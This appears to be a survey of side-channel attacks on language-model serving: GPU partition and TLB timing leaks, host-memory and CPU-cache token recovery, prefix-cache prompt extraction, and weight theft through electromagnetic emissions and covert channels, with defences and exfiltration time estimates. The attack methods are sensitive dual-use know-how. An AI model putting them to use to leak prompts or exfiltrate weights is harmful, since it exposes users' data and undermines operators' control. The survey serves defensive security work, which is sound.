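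Jin and colleagues showed that timing information can cross between virtual machines on cards that clouds share, but they did not test a language model, so their results don't show how much it would reveal about inference. Any attack of this kind can obtain only limited detail, because a turn lasts for milliseconds, long enough for a program to touch much of the TLB.

By March 2025, NVIDIA had decided that the leak was not a bug, and said that newer chips would isolate the TLBs better. Full separation requires new hardware. On existing cards, NVIDIA's virtualisation software could empty the TLBs after every turn, but each program would have to rebuild its entries, and Jin and colleagues doubt that this would be practical in production. Tenants can also disguise their own access pattern by adding random memory accesses, or move to another machine when they detect unusual losses of TLB entries.

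### MIG partitions

MIG protects much better against the attacks described so far. As a control, Fu and colleagues ran their timing program in a neighbouring partition, where it detected no activity. Gu and colleagues tried to push data out of another partition's L2 cache on an H100 but could not. A 2023 attack used a TLB that partitions shared on the older Ampere chips, but it worked only while the victim was loading a model. NVIDIA says it has closed that channel on Hopper, the H100's generation. Attacks through the PCIe bus need heavy traffic between host and GPU, and inference produces little of it once the whole model is in GPU memory.

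Two studies have nevertheless found leaks between MIG partitions on Hopper chips.

In *Behind Bars*, Gu and colleagues found that a memory barrier in one partition delays certain reads in the others by no more than a percent or two. A memory barrier makes the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. On Hopper chips, every kernel launch triggers a barrier, so a neighbour can follow the victim's kernel launches by timing its own reads. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, made about 19,000 launches.

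The attacker and the victim were ordinary users in different partitions and shared no data. The researchers recorded 300 runs of each of 20 open language models, varying the prompts, and the classifier identified the model with an F1 score of 94.28%. Knowing the model could help an attacker choose inputs that exploit its weaknesses. If a service sends different kinds of request to different models, knowing the model could also reveal something about the request.

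The researchers then measured the length of answers from GPT-Neo 1.3B. An answer of about 30 tokens took around 1.8 seconds, or nearly 60 milliseconds per token, which is long enough for a computer to measure easily. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack gave the exact token count 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to estimate because a model reads the whole prompt at once, in a step called prefill. On Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was so short that this was very difficult. Gu and colleagues suggest that the two lengths together could reveal the kind of task, but they base this on earlier work and did not test it.

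They also assumed that the victim processed a fixed number of requests at a time, which was one for the length measurements. With several requests in a batch, an attacker would see answers finish at different times but could not reliably tell which prompt each belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less under MIG, because people use small partitions for light work. That seems reasonable for a personal assistant or an internal tool, but less so for a small model with many customers.

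The experiments ran with no other tenants on the chip. The researchers measured the effect of noise only on a covert channel, whose capacity fell from 1.57 kilobits per second to between 0.77 and 0.93 while two other programs launched kernels. The signal is therefore still detectable under some noise, but nobody has measured how well the attack identifies models or counts tokens on a busy chip.

The H200 leaked in the same way as the H100. On the A30 and A100, kernel launches do not trigger barriers. Cooperating programs could still communicate across partitions on these older GPUs, but the attack on language models failed.

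A victim could hide its real barriers by paying for a second partition and issuing random barriers from it. Adding barriers to the main program instead would avoid that cost but slow the program's memory access considerably. Merging many short kernels into a few long ones would also weaken the signal, but it takes a lot of engineering, especially where a program depends on closed libraries. NVIDIA gave the researchers no plan for fixing Hopper chips, but said that its newer Blackwell chips weaken the signal by isolating partitions more strongly. AMD, whose MI300X has a similar feature that the researchers could not test, said it would advise customers to follow established practice against side channels.

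**PAGE404.** In October 2026 Nazaraliyev and colleagues described a different leak on the GH200, a module that links a CPU and a Hopper GPU so that the GPU can use host memory directly. Hardware counters record which blocks of host memory the GPU uses most, and the driver moves the busiest blocks into GPU memory. MIG instances share both the counters and the driver.

The two shared parts leak separately. Tenants compete for a limited pool of counters, so one tenant's activity can prevent another's block from moving. The driver also takes longer to move a block when it is busy with a neighbour's requests. The attacks on language models used this second delay, and the attacker only had to run ordinary programs in its own partition.

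The best classifier had an F1 score of 93.7% at identifying which of 20 language models the victim was running. A classifier trained on a machine at CloudLab, a research facility, was 72% accurate when tested on a machine at Lambda, a commercial cloud. An attacker who cannot train on the victim's own machine should expect a result closer to 72%.

The researchers ran 20 prompts through Gemma 3 1B, one at a time, and estimated the combined number of tokens in each prompt and its answer with an average error of 4.6. The clearest signal came from the victim's program starting up and shutting down. A service that keeps its model loaded does not shut down after each answer, so this version of the attack suits one-off jobs better than a permanent server.

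The same delays also revealed which of 25 standard CPU test programs a tenant was running, with about 89% accuracy, even when the tenant was not using the GPU.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not need the victim and the attacker to share an NVLink connection, because the delays arise in the driver, and their experiments support them on this point.

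NVIDIA's argument that the leak is coarse is stronger, since the attack recovered no text. The researchers think the counters could reveal, to within 5%, how often a victim uses a particular block of memory, but they have not used this to learn anything about a prompt. Whether a coarse leak matters also depends on the tenant. A hospital might not care if a neighbour learns that it uses a popular open model, but a company testing an unannounced product might.

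Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose a separate group of counters for each partition, which would require new hardware, and a driver that keeps the partitions' requests from delaying each other. They did not measure the overhead of either. Virtual GPUs would give each tenant its own driver, but NVIDIA does not support them on Arm-based machines such as the GH200, and the delays might reappear in the software that manages the virtual GPUs.

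Covert channels across MIG carry data much faster than these victims leaked it. On the GH200, two cooperating programs sent about 8,500 bits per second through the counters, with a 1.5% error rate. Fu and colleagues used even the card's power reading as a channel, sending 25,920 bits between partitions on an A100 without an error, at half a second per bit.

### Separate GPUs in one server

Tenants who each have a whole GPU may still share the links between GPUs. In the *NVBleed* attack, Zhang and colleagues used contention on NVLink to infer how the GPUs were communicating. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, the attack reveals only the overall pattern of communication and has to saturate the link, which becomes harder as links get faster.

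GPUs without NVLink still share the host machine. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied two tenants whose GPUs used host memory through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles memory requests. The attacker timed reads from its own part of host memory, and these reads slowed down when the victim's GPU wrote to many different places in host memory. Containers and separate user accounts made no difference.

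A model that fits in GPU memory does little of this writing. The successful attacks targeted models that were too large for their GPUs, or set up as if they were. These models kept some of their weights in host memory and moved data between host and GPU throughout each answer. The researchers tested five such models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

When the researchers fixed the answer lengths in advance, the attacker's estimates had a rank correlation with the true lengths of about 0.99, where 1 means a perfect ranking. When the model's own output determined the length, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. These results come from runs in which the attacker could tell where one answer ended and the next began, which it could do in six of nine runs with the three larger models. For sorting answers into short, medium and long, a cruder measure of how busy the victim was worked just as well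 on most of the models.

The researchers could also sometimes tell whether a model had refused a request, because many refusals are short. Accuracy was 95.5% on the smallest model. On the largest, it was 65% and 82% in two of three runs. The method was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B and failed on Mistral-7B, which gave full answers to prompts that the others refused.

The most useful result for judging commercial services is that Song and colleagues failed to make vLLM leak when it ran with LMCache, an add-on that keeps KV caches in host memory. They tried several methods, but detection stayed at chance even with 48 requests in progress at once. They suggest this is because the software writes to host memory in short bursts, with too little traffic on average to detect, although they ran the test on a different machine from their most successful attacks.

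Placing the tenants on different memory controllers almost removed the leak, cutting the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. This restricts where an operator can put each customer, and the researchers did not measure the effect on speed. Alternatively, the victim can write to a constant 256 MiB of host memory whatever it is doing. In the researchers' test, the attacker could then do no better than guess, but this defence uses memory bandwidth all the time.

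### Recovering words through the CPU

The host usually converts text to tokens and back, using tables in which each token has its own location. The CPU's caches hold recently used data, so another program on the same CPU can sometimes time its own reads to tell which part of a table the victim has just used. This is enough to reveal tokens, and therefore words.

Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, monitored accesses to the embedding table, which gives the model a list of numbers for each token. The attacker did not need access to the GPU running the model, only a program on the same CPU as the victim that shared the physical memory holding the victim's table. This sharing can happen when an operating system finds identical data in two programs and keeps one copy to save space.

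From a single observation, the attack recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text and 80 to 90% of an API key, a secret code programs use to identify themselves. The key was easier to recover because it drew on a small set of tokens. An attacker who watches more tokens at once misses more of them, because the model's own computation keeps pushing the evidence out of the cache. Turning off memory sharing between tenants blocks this method, but the machine needs more memory.

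*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not need a shared table. It targets the step that turns each new token back into text, which nearly every service performs. The attacker was an ordinary program running on the same physical CPU core as the victim, on a personal computer with a locally hosted model. Many processors let two programs share a core through a feature called simultaneous multithreading. The attacker first queried the model to learn which cache activity went with which token, which took six minutes with carefully chosen queries or about three hours with ordinary ones.

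Many tokens leave similar traces, so the researchers trained a second language model to guess the text from the sequence. In tests on general conversation with two small open models, another AI model judged that the reconstruction had the right meaning for 26 to 62% of answer openings and 57 to 87% of full answers.

The judge sometimes counted inaccurate reconstructions as successes, including one that turned fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into "Cyanobacteria and fungi". But the attack also recovered a whole sentence about exercise and depression word for word. In a live test on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the success rate for openings was 30%.

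Switching off simultaneous multithreading prevents the attack, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25 to 35%. The software could also force the attacker to learn the pattern again by rearranging its table from time to time or restarting often, but restarts make users wait while the model reloads.

These two attacks concern ordinary, unprotected programs. Leaks from confidential virtual machines are a separate problem.

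### How much applies to large services?

The studies differ in what they recovered as well as in how much the tenants shared:

| Study | What the tenants shared | Model identity | Length | Other facts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One GPU, in turns | Image networks only | Not tested | Websites | Not tested |
| Fu and colleagues | One GPU, in turns | Not tested | Not tested | Approval setting | Not tested |
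| Jin and colleagues | One GPU, through virtual machines | Not tested | Not tested | Websites, a player's position | Not tested |
| Gu and colleagues | One GPU with MIG | Yes | To the token | Kind of task, untested | No |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | One GPU with MIG | Yes | Within a few tokens | CPU programs | No |
| Song and colleagues | One server, separate GPUs | Not tested | Approximate | Refusals, on some models | No |
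| Adiletta and Sunar | One CPU | Known beforehand | Not tested | API keys | Some |
| Weiss and colleagues | One CPU core | Not needed | Not tested | Topic | Some |

Large commercial models fill whole GPUs, so no outside tenant shares their chips, and the attacks on time slicing, virtual GPUs and MIG are not possible. If the company rents complete servers, the attacks through host memory and the CPU are not possible either, unless an intruder is already running programs on those servers. What other customers of the same model can learn from shared prompt caches is a separate question.

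Batching protects individual users even when an outside tenant shares the machine, because the delays that tenant observes reflect the load of the whole batch. In Song and colleagues' experiments, when two answers were generated at once, the attacker could distinguish only two separate periods of activity in 60 requests. It also could not separate answers less than about a second apart. A more sophisticated attack might separate some of them, but nobody has shown this on a busy service.

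Batching probably hides the model's identity less than it hides conversation length, because every conversation in the batch runs through the same layers. Software that runs the same kernels at each step would hide differences between prompts, but a neighbour could still identify the model from the fixed sequence of kernels. This reveals little if the service already advertises which model it runs.

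The results apply most directly to small deployments, such as a company running a modest model on a MIG partition, a rented fraction of a GPU, or an agent on a desktop computer that also runs untrusted software. These are also the deployments where it is realistic to assume that the model handles one request at a time. An operator can avoid nearly all leaks between tenants by giving each customer a whole server, but then pays for idle capacity that sharing would have used.

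Batching does nothing against covert channels, because the sender controls its own activity. Song and colleagues' channel between separate GPUs carried only 20 bits per second, but malicious software that already had a 256-bit encryption key could send it over that channel in about 13 seconds.

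## Can other customers of a model service recover a prompt?

Customers with an ordinary account on a model service can sometimes find out whether someone else has recently sent a particular text, and researchers have rebuilt parts of prompts this way in laboratory tests. The main leak comes from prefix caching, the reuse of one prompt's KV cache for another that begins the same way. Most large commercial services now keep a separate cache for each customer, so one customer can't probe another's prompts. The remaining risk is mainly to users of applications that send everyone's requests through one account, and to users of self-hosted systems that share a cache by default.

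### How a fast answer reveals a match

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, and the server can skip that part of prefill for the second prompt. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), a paper on preventing this leak, describes how serving engines find a match:

1. The engine cuts the prompt into blocks of equal length and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the first block.
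2. It hashes each later block together with the previous block's fingerprint, so every fingerprint stands for all the text up to that point.
3. It looks the fingerprints up in order, reuses stored blocks until it reaches one that is missing, and computes the rest.

The fingerprints depend on the text alone, so a request can match blocks that another customer's prompt left behind.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated how much time a match saves. For a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, the best-case figures for one token are:

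computing it: 2 × 7 billion operations ÷ 312 trillion per second ≈ 0.045 ms

reading it from the cache: 0.5 MB ÷ 1.5 TB per second ≈ 0.00035 ms

The time saved on a single token is tiny compared with ordinary network delays, but the total grows with the number of cached tokens. At these rates, a 5,000-token opening takes 225 ms to compute and less than 2 ms to read from the cache. When the researchers timed commercial services in August 2024 with requests of 200 to 2,000 tokens, answers typically started several hundred milliseconds sooner if the opening was cached.

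The attacker measures this delay on their own computer by timing the answers to their own requests. Renting whole servers or dividing GPUs with MIG therefore does nothing to stop this leak, though it helps against leaks from hardware contention.

### Guessing a prompt one token at a time

A fast answer only confirms that the attacker's guess matches the beginning of the prompt. To recover an unknown prompt, the attacker has to extend the guess a little at a time, usually with a language model that proposes likely next tokens.

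Song and colleagues tried a timing attack on a chatbot's system prompt, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a local network. A single timing measurement detected 88% of one-token matches and falsely flagged 10% of wrong guesses. Repeated measurements raised the detection rate to 99% and lowered the false-positive rate to 0.3%. The full attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy and needed about 111 requests per token.

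For the more successful half of the 200 target prompts, the attack recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens per prompt, and its best single result was 81 tokens, so the 89% figure is not the share of prompts it recovered. The attacker stopped after 80 wrong guesses at the same position, and the main limit was how well the language model could predict the next word.

The attacker also had several advantages. They could make the chatbot load its system prompt into the cache whenever they liked, clear the cache between measurements, and train the guessing model on many similar prompts.

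*I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, presented an attack called PromptPeek at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. SGLang, a popular open-source serving engine, can prioritize the waiting request with the longest cached match, so the order in which answers come back shows which guess was right. This signal doesn't require precise timing and is less sensitive to small delays, but it exists only on engines that schedule requests this way.

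### What the attacker already knows

PromptPeek's reported success rates are 95% with no prior knowledge of the prompt, 99% when the attacker knows the template and wants the user's details, and 98% when the attacker knows the details and wants the template. These figures count partial recoveries as successes. The numbers of prompts that the attack recovered completely show much better how prior knowledge helps:

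| What the attacker knew | 180 marketplace prompts | 153 role-playing prompts | 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 120 | 899 |
| The template | 170 | 151 | 997 |
| The user's details and the model's answer | 102 | 150 | 995 |

The marketplace prompts contained typos, emojis and irregular layouts, which made them hard to guess from scratch. With the template, the attacker only had to fill in the blanks. Wu and colleagues used 60 requests to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height from a health form. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests to recover without background knowledge and 24 with it.

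The people most at risk are therefore those who put private details into a form or application whose fixed wording is public. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic detector found personal information in 19 to 27% of prompts in three collections of chats. When those details were hidden, a small language model could recover them in 23 to 53% of cases. This test measured how easily the details could be guessed, not whether a timing attack would have confirmed them.

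An attacker who already has a full copy of a document can check whether another user has uploaded it, without guessing the text. Song and colleagues tested this over the internet with an application they built on DeepSeek's commercial service. The attacker identified which of 200 long documents another user had submitted, with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate. The researchers give the example of a law firm whose interest in a merger becomes known before the merger is public.

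This demonstration is the most realistic because it used a real service and needed only one timing per document. It worked because the application sent all its users' requests through a single DeepSeek account.

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one when a new question means nearly the same thing as an earlier one. A match often saves several seconds because the model doesn't have to generate an answer, and the attacker doesn't need the exact wording. In a test with medical requests, Song and colleagues could tell whether a user had linked a particular name to a particular condition. They detected 81.4% of true cases with one request and 95.4% with five. With five requests, they also had false positives in 15.2% of cases where the name was right but the condition was wrong.

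### Model size and traffic

A larger model takes longer to compute a token, so a match saves more time. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks against three models. They kept only one request in progress at a time, which favours the attacker.

| Attack and target | Signal | 1.8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird: one token out of 467 | Time | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
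| InputSnatch: a name and medical condition out of 250,000 pairs | Time | 0% | 34.2% | 59.4% |
| OptiLeak: one sensitive token, with up to 10,000 guesses | Order of answers | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% |

The two timing attacks become much more effective as model size increases, but the attack based on the order of answers does not. Faster chips hinder the attacker. Pennas and colleagues found a much smaller time difference on an H100 than on an A100 running the same model.

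They also found that heavy traffic almost completely hides the timing difference between cached and uncached requests, because requests spend most of their time waiting in a queue. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured this on a vLLM server that was serving real users. With only those users' traffic, a cached request was faster than an uncached one in about 65% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. With added load this fell as low as 53%, and it was 57% at the heaviest load. Abu Bakar does not regard traffic as a defence, because the signal never disappeared. Two smaller tests with SGLang were inconclusive.

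Traffic also pushes old prompts out of the cache. PromptPeek recovered less text once there were more than 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second to a single GPU. A busy service would have had far more traffic than that. But operators now also keep caches in host memory or on disk, sometimes for hours, which gives an attacker more time.

### The audit of commercial services

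In September and October 2024, researchers at Stanford University tested 17 providers for caches shared between customers. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, played both victim and attacker:

1. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent.
2. The attacker's account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and recorded how long the answer took.
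3. For comparison, the researchers timed prompts made of new random letters, which could not match anything in a cache.
4. After 250 timings of each kind, they ran a statistical test. They reported caching only if a difference that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without it.

The researchers first tested for caching within one user's account, then for sharing between users in the same organisation, and finally for sharing between unrelated users.

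Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said.

The researchers told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model.

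The audit could also miss a leak. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's responses showed that it was reusing cached tokens. The document test described above detected a timing difference there, probably because its documents were two to five times as long as the audit's prompts.

Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts and failed. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single mistake ruins every later guess. Their guesses also entered the cache, so a repeated measurement could match their own earlier guess instead of the victim's prompt. They considered the laboratory attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* unlikely to threaten real services at the time, but thought that known templates might make extraction easier. PromptPeek's results support their view of templates. However, its developers tested it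 only on their own server and note that, in a cloud, an attacker's request may not reach the GPU that holds the victim's cache.

### Competition within a batch

Batching can leak prompts in some mixture-of-experts models even without a shared cache. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch, up to a limit. One customer's tokens can therefore displace another's and change the other customer's output. The researchers submitted guesses in the same batch as the victim's prompt and watched for such changes, which let them recover the whole prompt at an average of about 100 queries per token.

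The attacker's requests must repeatedly share a batch with the victim's prompt, which a customer of a large service can't normally arrange. The demonstration used a two-layer version of Mixtral, an open model, modified to use expert-choice routing. It also depended on how one software library handles tied scores. This competition doesn't occur when each token chooses its own experts and there is no shared limit, as in the ordinary Mixtral.

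### Observers of encrypted traffic

Someone who can watch a user's network connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a public Wi-Fi network, can learn about a conversation without having an account with the service. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets. Many services send an answer token by token, so packet sizes can reveal the length of each token. Weiss and others showed in 2024 that these lengths are enough to reconstruct parts of answers. In the same year, Carlini and Nasr inferred conversation topics from the gaps between packets. These gaps vary because of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, so predictable text arrives faster. Services can hide the sizes by padding packets or sending tokens in groups. Hiding the gaps means sending tokens at a steady rate, which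 loses some of the speed gained from speculative decoding.

### Separate caches

An operator can stop customers from probing each other by giving each one a separate cache. In vLLM, the operator can do this by adding a secret value to each customer's fingerprints, so identical texts from two customers no longer match. In Yan and Zhang's tests, separate caches cut the success of all three attacks to 1% or less.

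The server then has to process the same text again for each customer. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the median wait for the first token rose by 44 to 46%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a server with a shared cache could handle about 1.6 times as many requests as one without.

Researchers disagree about how much of caching's benefit is lost when users have separate caches. Gu and colleagues expect most of the benefit to remain, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Pennas and colleagues cite measurements in which up to 30% of requests reused text from other users. The loss is probably larger when a company's staff all ask about the same handbook than when strangers ask a chatbot their own questions.

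### Selective sharing

Selective sharing is meant to keep more of the benefit by isolating only what needs protection. SafeKV, a system from 2025, classifies prompts as sensitive or public and isolates the sensitive ones. In Yan and Zhang's tests, it added no noticeable delay to public prompts, but up to 2% of attacks still succeeded where it had misclassified a sensitive prompt as public.

CacheSolidarity ignores the content and looks at who uses it:

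1. Each cache entry records which customer created it.
2. When a second customer reuses an entry, the system flags it.
3. After that, a customer who reaches the flagged entry can continue only into entries they created themselves. The server computes everything else again.

Customers can therefore share a common opening, but an attacker can't keep testing guesses about what comes after it. The average wait for the first token was within about 5 to 10% of an unprotected server's, and up to 30% shorter than with separate caches.

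The method doesn't protect a secret in the first block of a prompt, or one that the attacker guesses correctly on the first attempt before anyone else has reused that text. In the four collections of prompts that Pennas and colleagues examined, secrets appeared in the first block of at most 1.35% of prompts, and an attacker could have guessed about 3% on the first attempt. The system can also switch off its protection when heavy traffic hides the timing difference. That would be risky on an engine that serves the longest match first, because PromptPeek doesn't rely on the timing difference.

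A simpler measure is to reuse text only in larger pieces, so that the attacker has to guess several tokens at once. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, requiring at least four tokens per piece reduced the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49% and roughly doubled the requests needed per recovered token. vLLM usually uses blocks of 16 tokens, which makes blind guessing much harder, but an attacker who knows the template may need to guess only a name or a number in a block.

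### Added delay

The server can also keep a shared cache but delay fast answers so that they take about as long as slow ones. This still saves the operator computing time, but customers no longer get faster responses.

*Mirage* adds the delay only when someone appears to be guessing:

1. The operator decides which openings to monitor, such as everything sent to a medical service.
2. For each logged-in user, the system counts how many different continuations they try after the same opening. The first one gets a normal, fast answer.
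3. If the user soon tries another, the system holds back the first token until a time typical of a slow uncached answer, and delays all later tokens by the same amount so that the gaps between them look natural.
4. The count fades while the user is inactive. After two quick attempts, it takes a little over two minutes to fall back to the limit.

In a test with the 8-billion-parameter model, a legitimate first request took 150 ms and a request during an attack took 418 ms. Each of the three attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Monitoring 10,000 openings used about 35 MB of host memory and no GPU memory.

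The same rule could also slow answers for a doctor who quickly asks two different questions about one patient's record. Because each logged-in user has a separate count, someone with many accounts would appear to get one fast guess from each. Delaying answers also doesn't help if the service reports how many tokens came from the cache, as DeepSeek does, or charges less for them.

### What the providers document

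Pennas and colleagues summarise who can share a cache at the main providers:

| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in one organisation |
| Anthropic | Users in one workspace, a division of an organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of one account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of one project |
| vLLM, run by the operator | Everyone, unless the operator separates them |

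Anthropic previously allowed sharing across a whole organisation. vLLM added its option for separate caches after the leak received a public vulnerability number, CVE-2025-46570.

Commercial services draw these boundaries between paying customers. A company that builds an application on such a service usually has a single account for all its users, so the provider may treat strangers as members of one organisation. The company has to separate its users itself, for example with the per-customer cache keys that OpenAI recommends, and the users cannot easily check whether it has.

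## How much of a model's weights could leak?

An attacker may learn which model is running, learn its architecture, copy a small set of weights added by fine-tuning, or copy the full weights. Published attacks can often identify a model, and some have recovered an architecture. Researchers have used electromagnetic emissions to recover a few hundred weights of a tiny network and a single weight of a language model. Copying weights in bulk has required direct access to GPU memory or to the connection that carries the weights there.

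### The model's identity and architecture

An attacker can usually use timing attacks across MIG partitions to identify which of a set of open models is running, and then download that model's weights. These attacks reveal much less about a company's private model, which would not be among the candidates.

A model's architecture is the number, types and sizes of its layers and the connections between them. A thief who has only the architecture still has to train the model. Jain and colleagues note that earlier researchers inferred architectures from memory traces, kernel launches, and inputs and outputs, and in their own tests they assume the attacker already knows the architecture. The 2024 TPUXtract attack used electromagnetic measurements to recover the layer settings, but not the weights, of models on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices.

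RAND, a US research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a model's architecture is harder to protect than its weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees need to know it. RAND's later report on protecting technical ideas, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways to steal them and mainly recommends limiting how many people and systems hold a complete idea.

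### Weights from electromagnetic emissions

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, and the changing currents give off electromagnetic radiation. An attacker who knows the model's inputs can guess a weight, predict how the emissions should vary between inputs, and compare the prediction with recordings. The correct guess should fit best. Each recording is very noisy, so the attacker needs a great many of them.

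*BarraCUDA* (2023) applied this method to the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the attacker had physical access to the device, knew the model's architecture and chose its inputs. Extracting weights from an image-recognition network took about 15 million recordings over 10 days.

BarraCUDA targeted a GPU's general-purpose circuits, but language models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from tensor-core calculations for the first time. They held a probe close to the exposed chip of a newer Jetson and recovered all 288 weights (288 bytes) in the first layer of a two-layer image network.

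The attack needed about 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, far fewer than BarraCUDA did. A GPU multiplies the same weight by many inputs at once. The researchers predicted the combined emissions of these multiplications, while earlier work had modelled only one. When they also combined measurements from different moments in the same run, they found one weight after about 10,000 recordings.

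The researchers then tried a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop card. They left the card intact and placed an antenna 100 cm away, behind glass. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, so an antenna can reveal the length of an answer much as a neighbour's timing measurements can. Statistical tests also showed that the emissions varied with the model's inputs, but the researchers did not reconstruct any text. Every prompt in the batch was identical in those tests, which would not normally happen in a service with many users.

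Horvath and colleagues targeted one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each target, which left 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one target, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The experiment recovered one weight and narrowed down two more, of the model's roughly one billion. The researchers say that exploiting the distant signal is "not yet practical".

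Two obstacles make language models harder to attack than the image network. On the Jetson, the researchers set most of the inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single unknown weight. An attacker cannot set a language model's inputs to zero in the same way, because the user chooses tokens, which the model converts to fixed lists of numbers. An attacker who did not know the neighbouring weights would also have to search up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, for each weight.

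Metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance, but it does much less against someone who can open the machine and hold a probe to the chip. The defences against such a probe are to mix random values into the calculation or vary its order, so that the emissions no longer match the attacker's predictions.

### Fine-tuned additions as a target

Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to steal all the weights. Many companies start from an open model and adapt it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition. The attacker can download the original and only has to steal the addition.

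For each matrix it adapts, LoRA adds two thin matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank:

added weights = rank × (number of inputs + number of outputs)

In Llama-3-70B, the query matrix of each layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, and the value matrix has 8,192 inputs and 1,024 outputs. Adapting both with a rank of 16 adds 409,600 weights per layer, or about 33 million over 80 layers. At 2 bytes each, the added weights take up 66 MB, compared with 140 GB for the original model.

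An addition like this is a far more realistic target than a whole model, and it may account for most of a small company's investment. But *Kraken* does not demonstrate the theft of one. The language-model weights it targeted belonged to the original open model, and recovering 33 million weights is much harder than recovering one.

### How long a slow leak would take

The time needed to send data through a hidden channel is its size in bits divided by the channel's speed. The fastest low-error channel that Nazaraliyev and colleagues built between MIG partitions carried 8,500 bits per second. For a prompt of 8 kB and for a terabyte of weights, that gives:

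8,000 × 8 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 7.5 seconds

1,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 941 million seconds ≈ 30 years

Direct copying from GPU memory is much faster. In a test, Jain and colleagues copied 48 GB in about 45 seconds, or 8.5 billion bits per second, which is a million times the speed of the hidden channel.

| Data | Size | Hidden channel, 8,500 bits per second | Direct copy, 8.5 billion bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
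| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| Long prompt | 8 kB | 7.5 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| LoRA addition to Llama-3-70B | 66 MB | 17 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| Llama-3-70B | 140 GB | 4 years | 2 minutes |
| Very large model | 1 TB | 30 years | 16 minutes |

Slow channels are therefore a serious threat to keys and prompts and a possible threat to small additions, but they are a poor way to steal a large model. The figures in the hidden-channel column also overstate what an attacker could get from an unwilling victim, because they assume a cooperating program on the victim's side. No timing attack between tenants has extracted a model's weights without that cooperation.

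An attacker could shorten the 30 years, though. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also reached 15,500 bits per second with about 5% errors, which would cut the time to 16 years. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would divide the time by four, but the model's quality would suffer somewhat. A large service runs many copies of its model, and if malicious programs on 1,000 machines each sent a different part of the weights, a terabyte would take 11 days. But an attacker who had compromised that many machines would probably have a faster way to get the data out.

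The size of the weights also gives no protection if the attacker can get an encrypted copy another way, such as from a stolen backup, because the attacker then needs only the key. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, but that a side channel can leak the key that decrypts them. The rules for releasing such keys to a machine therefore matter as much as the strength of the encryption.

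### Copying weights in bulk

A hidden channel's speed does not limit an attacker who controls the host or, as in GPUBreach, the GPU's page tables.

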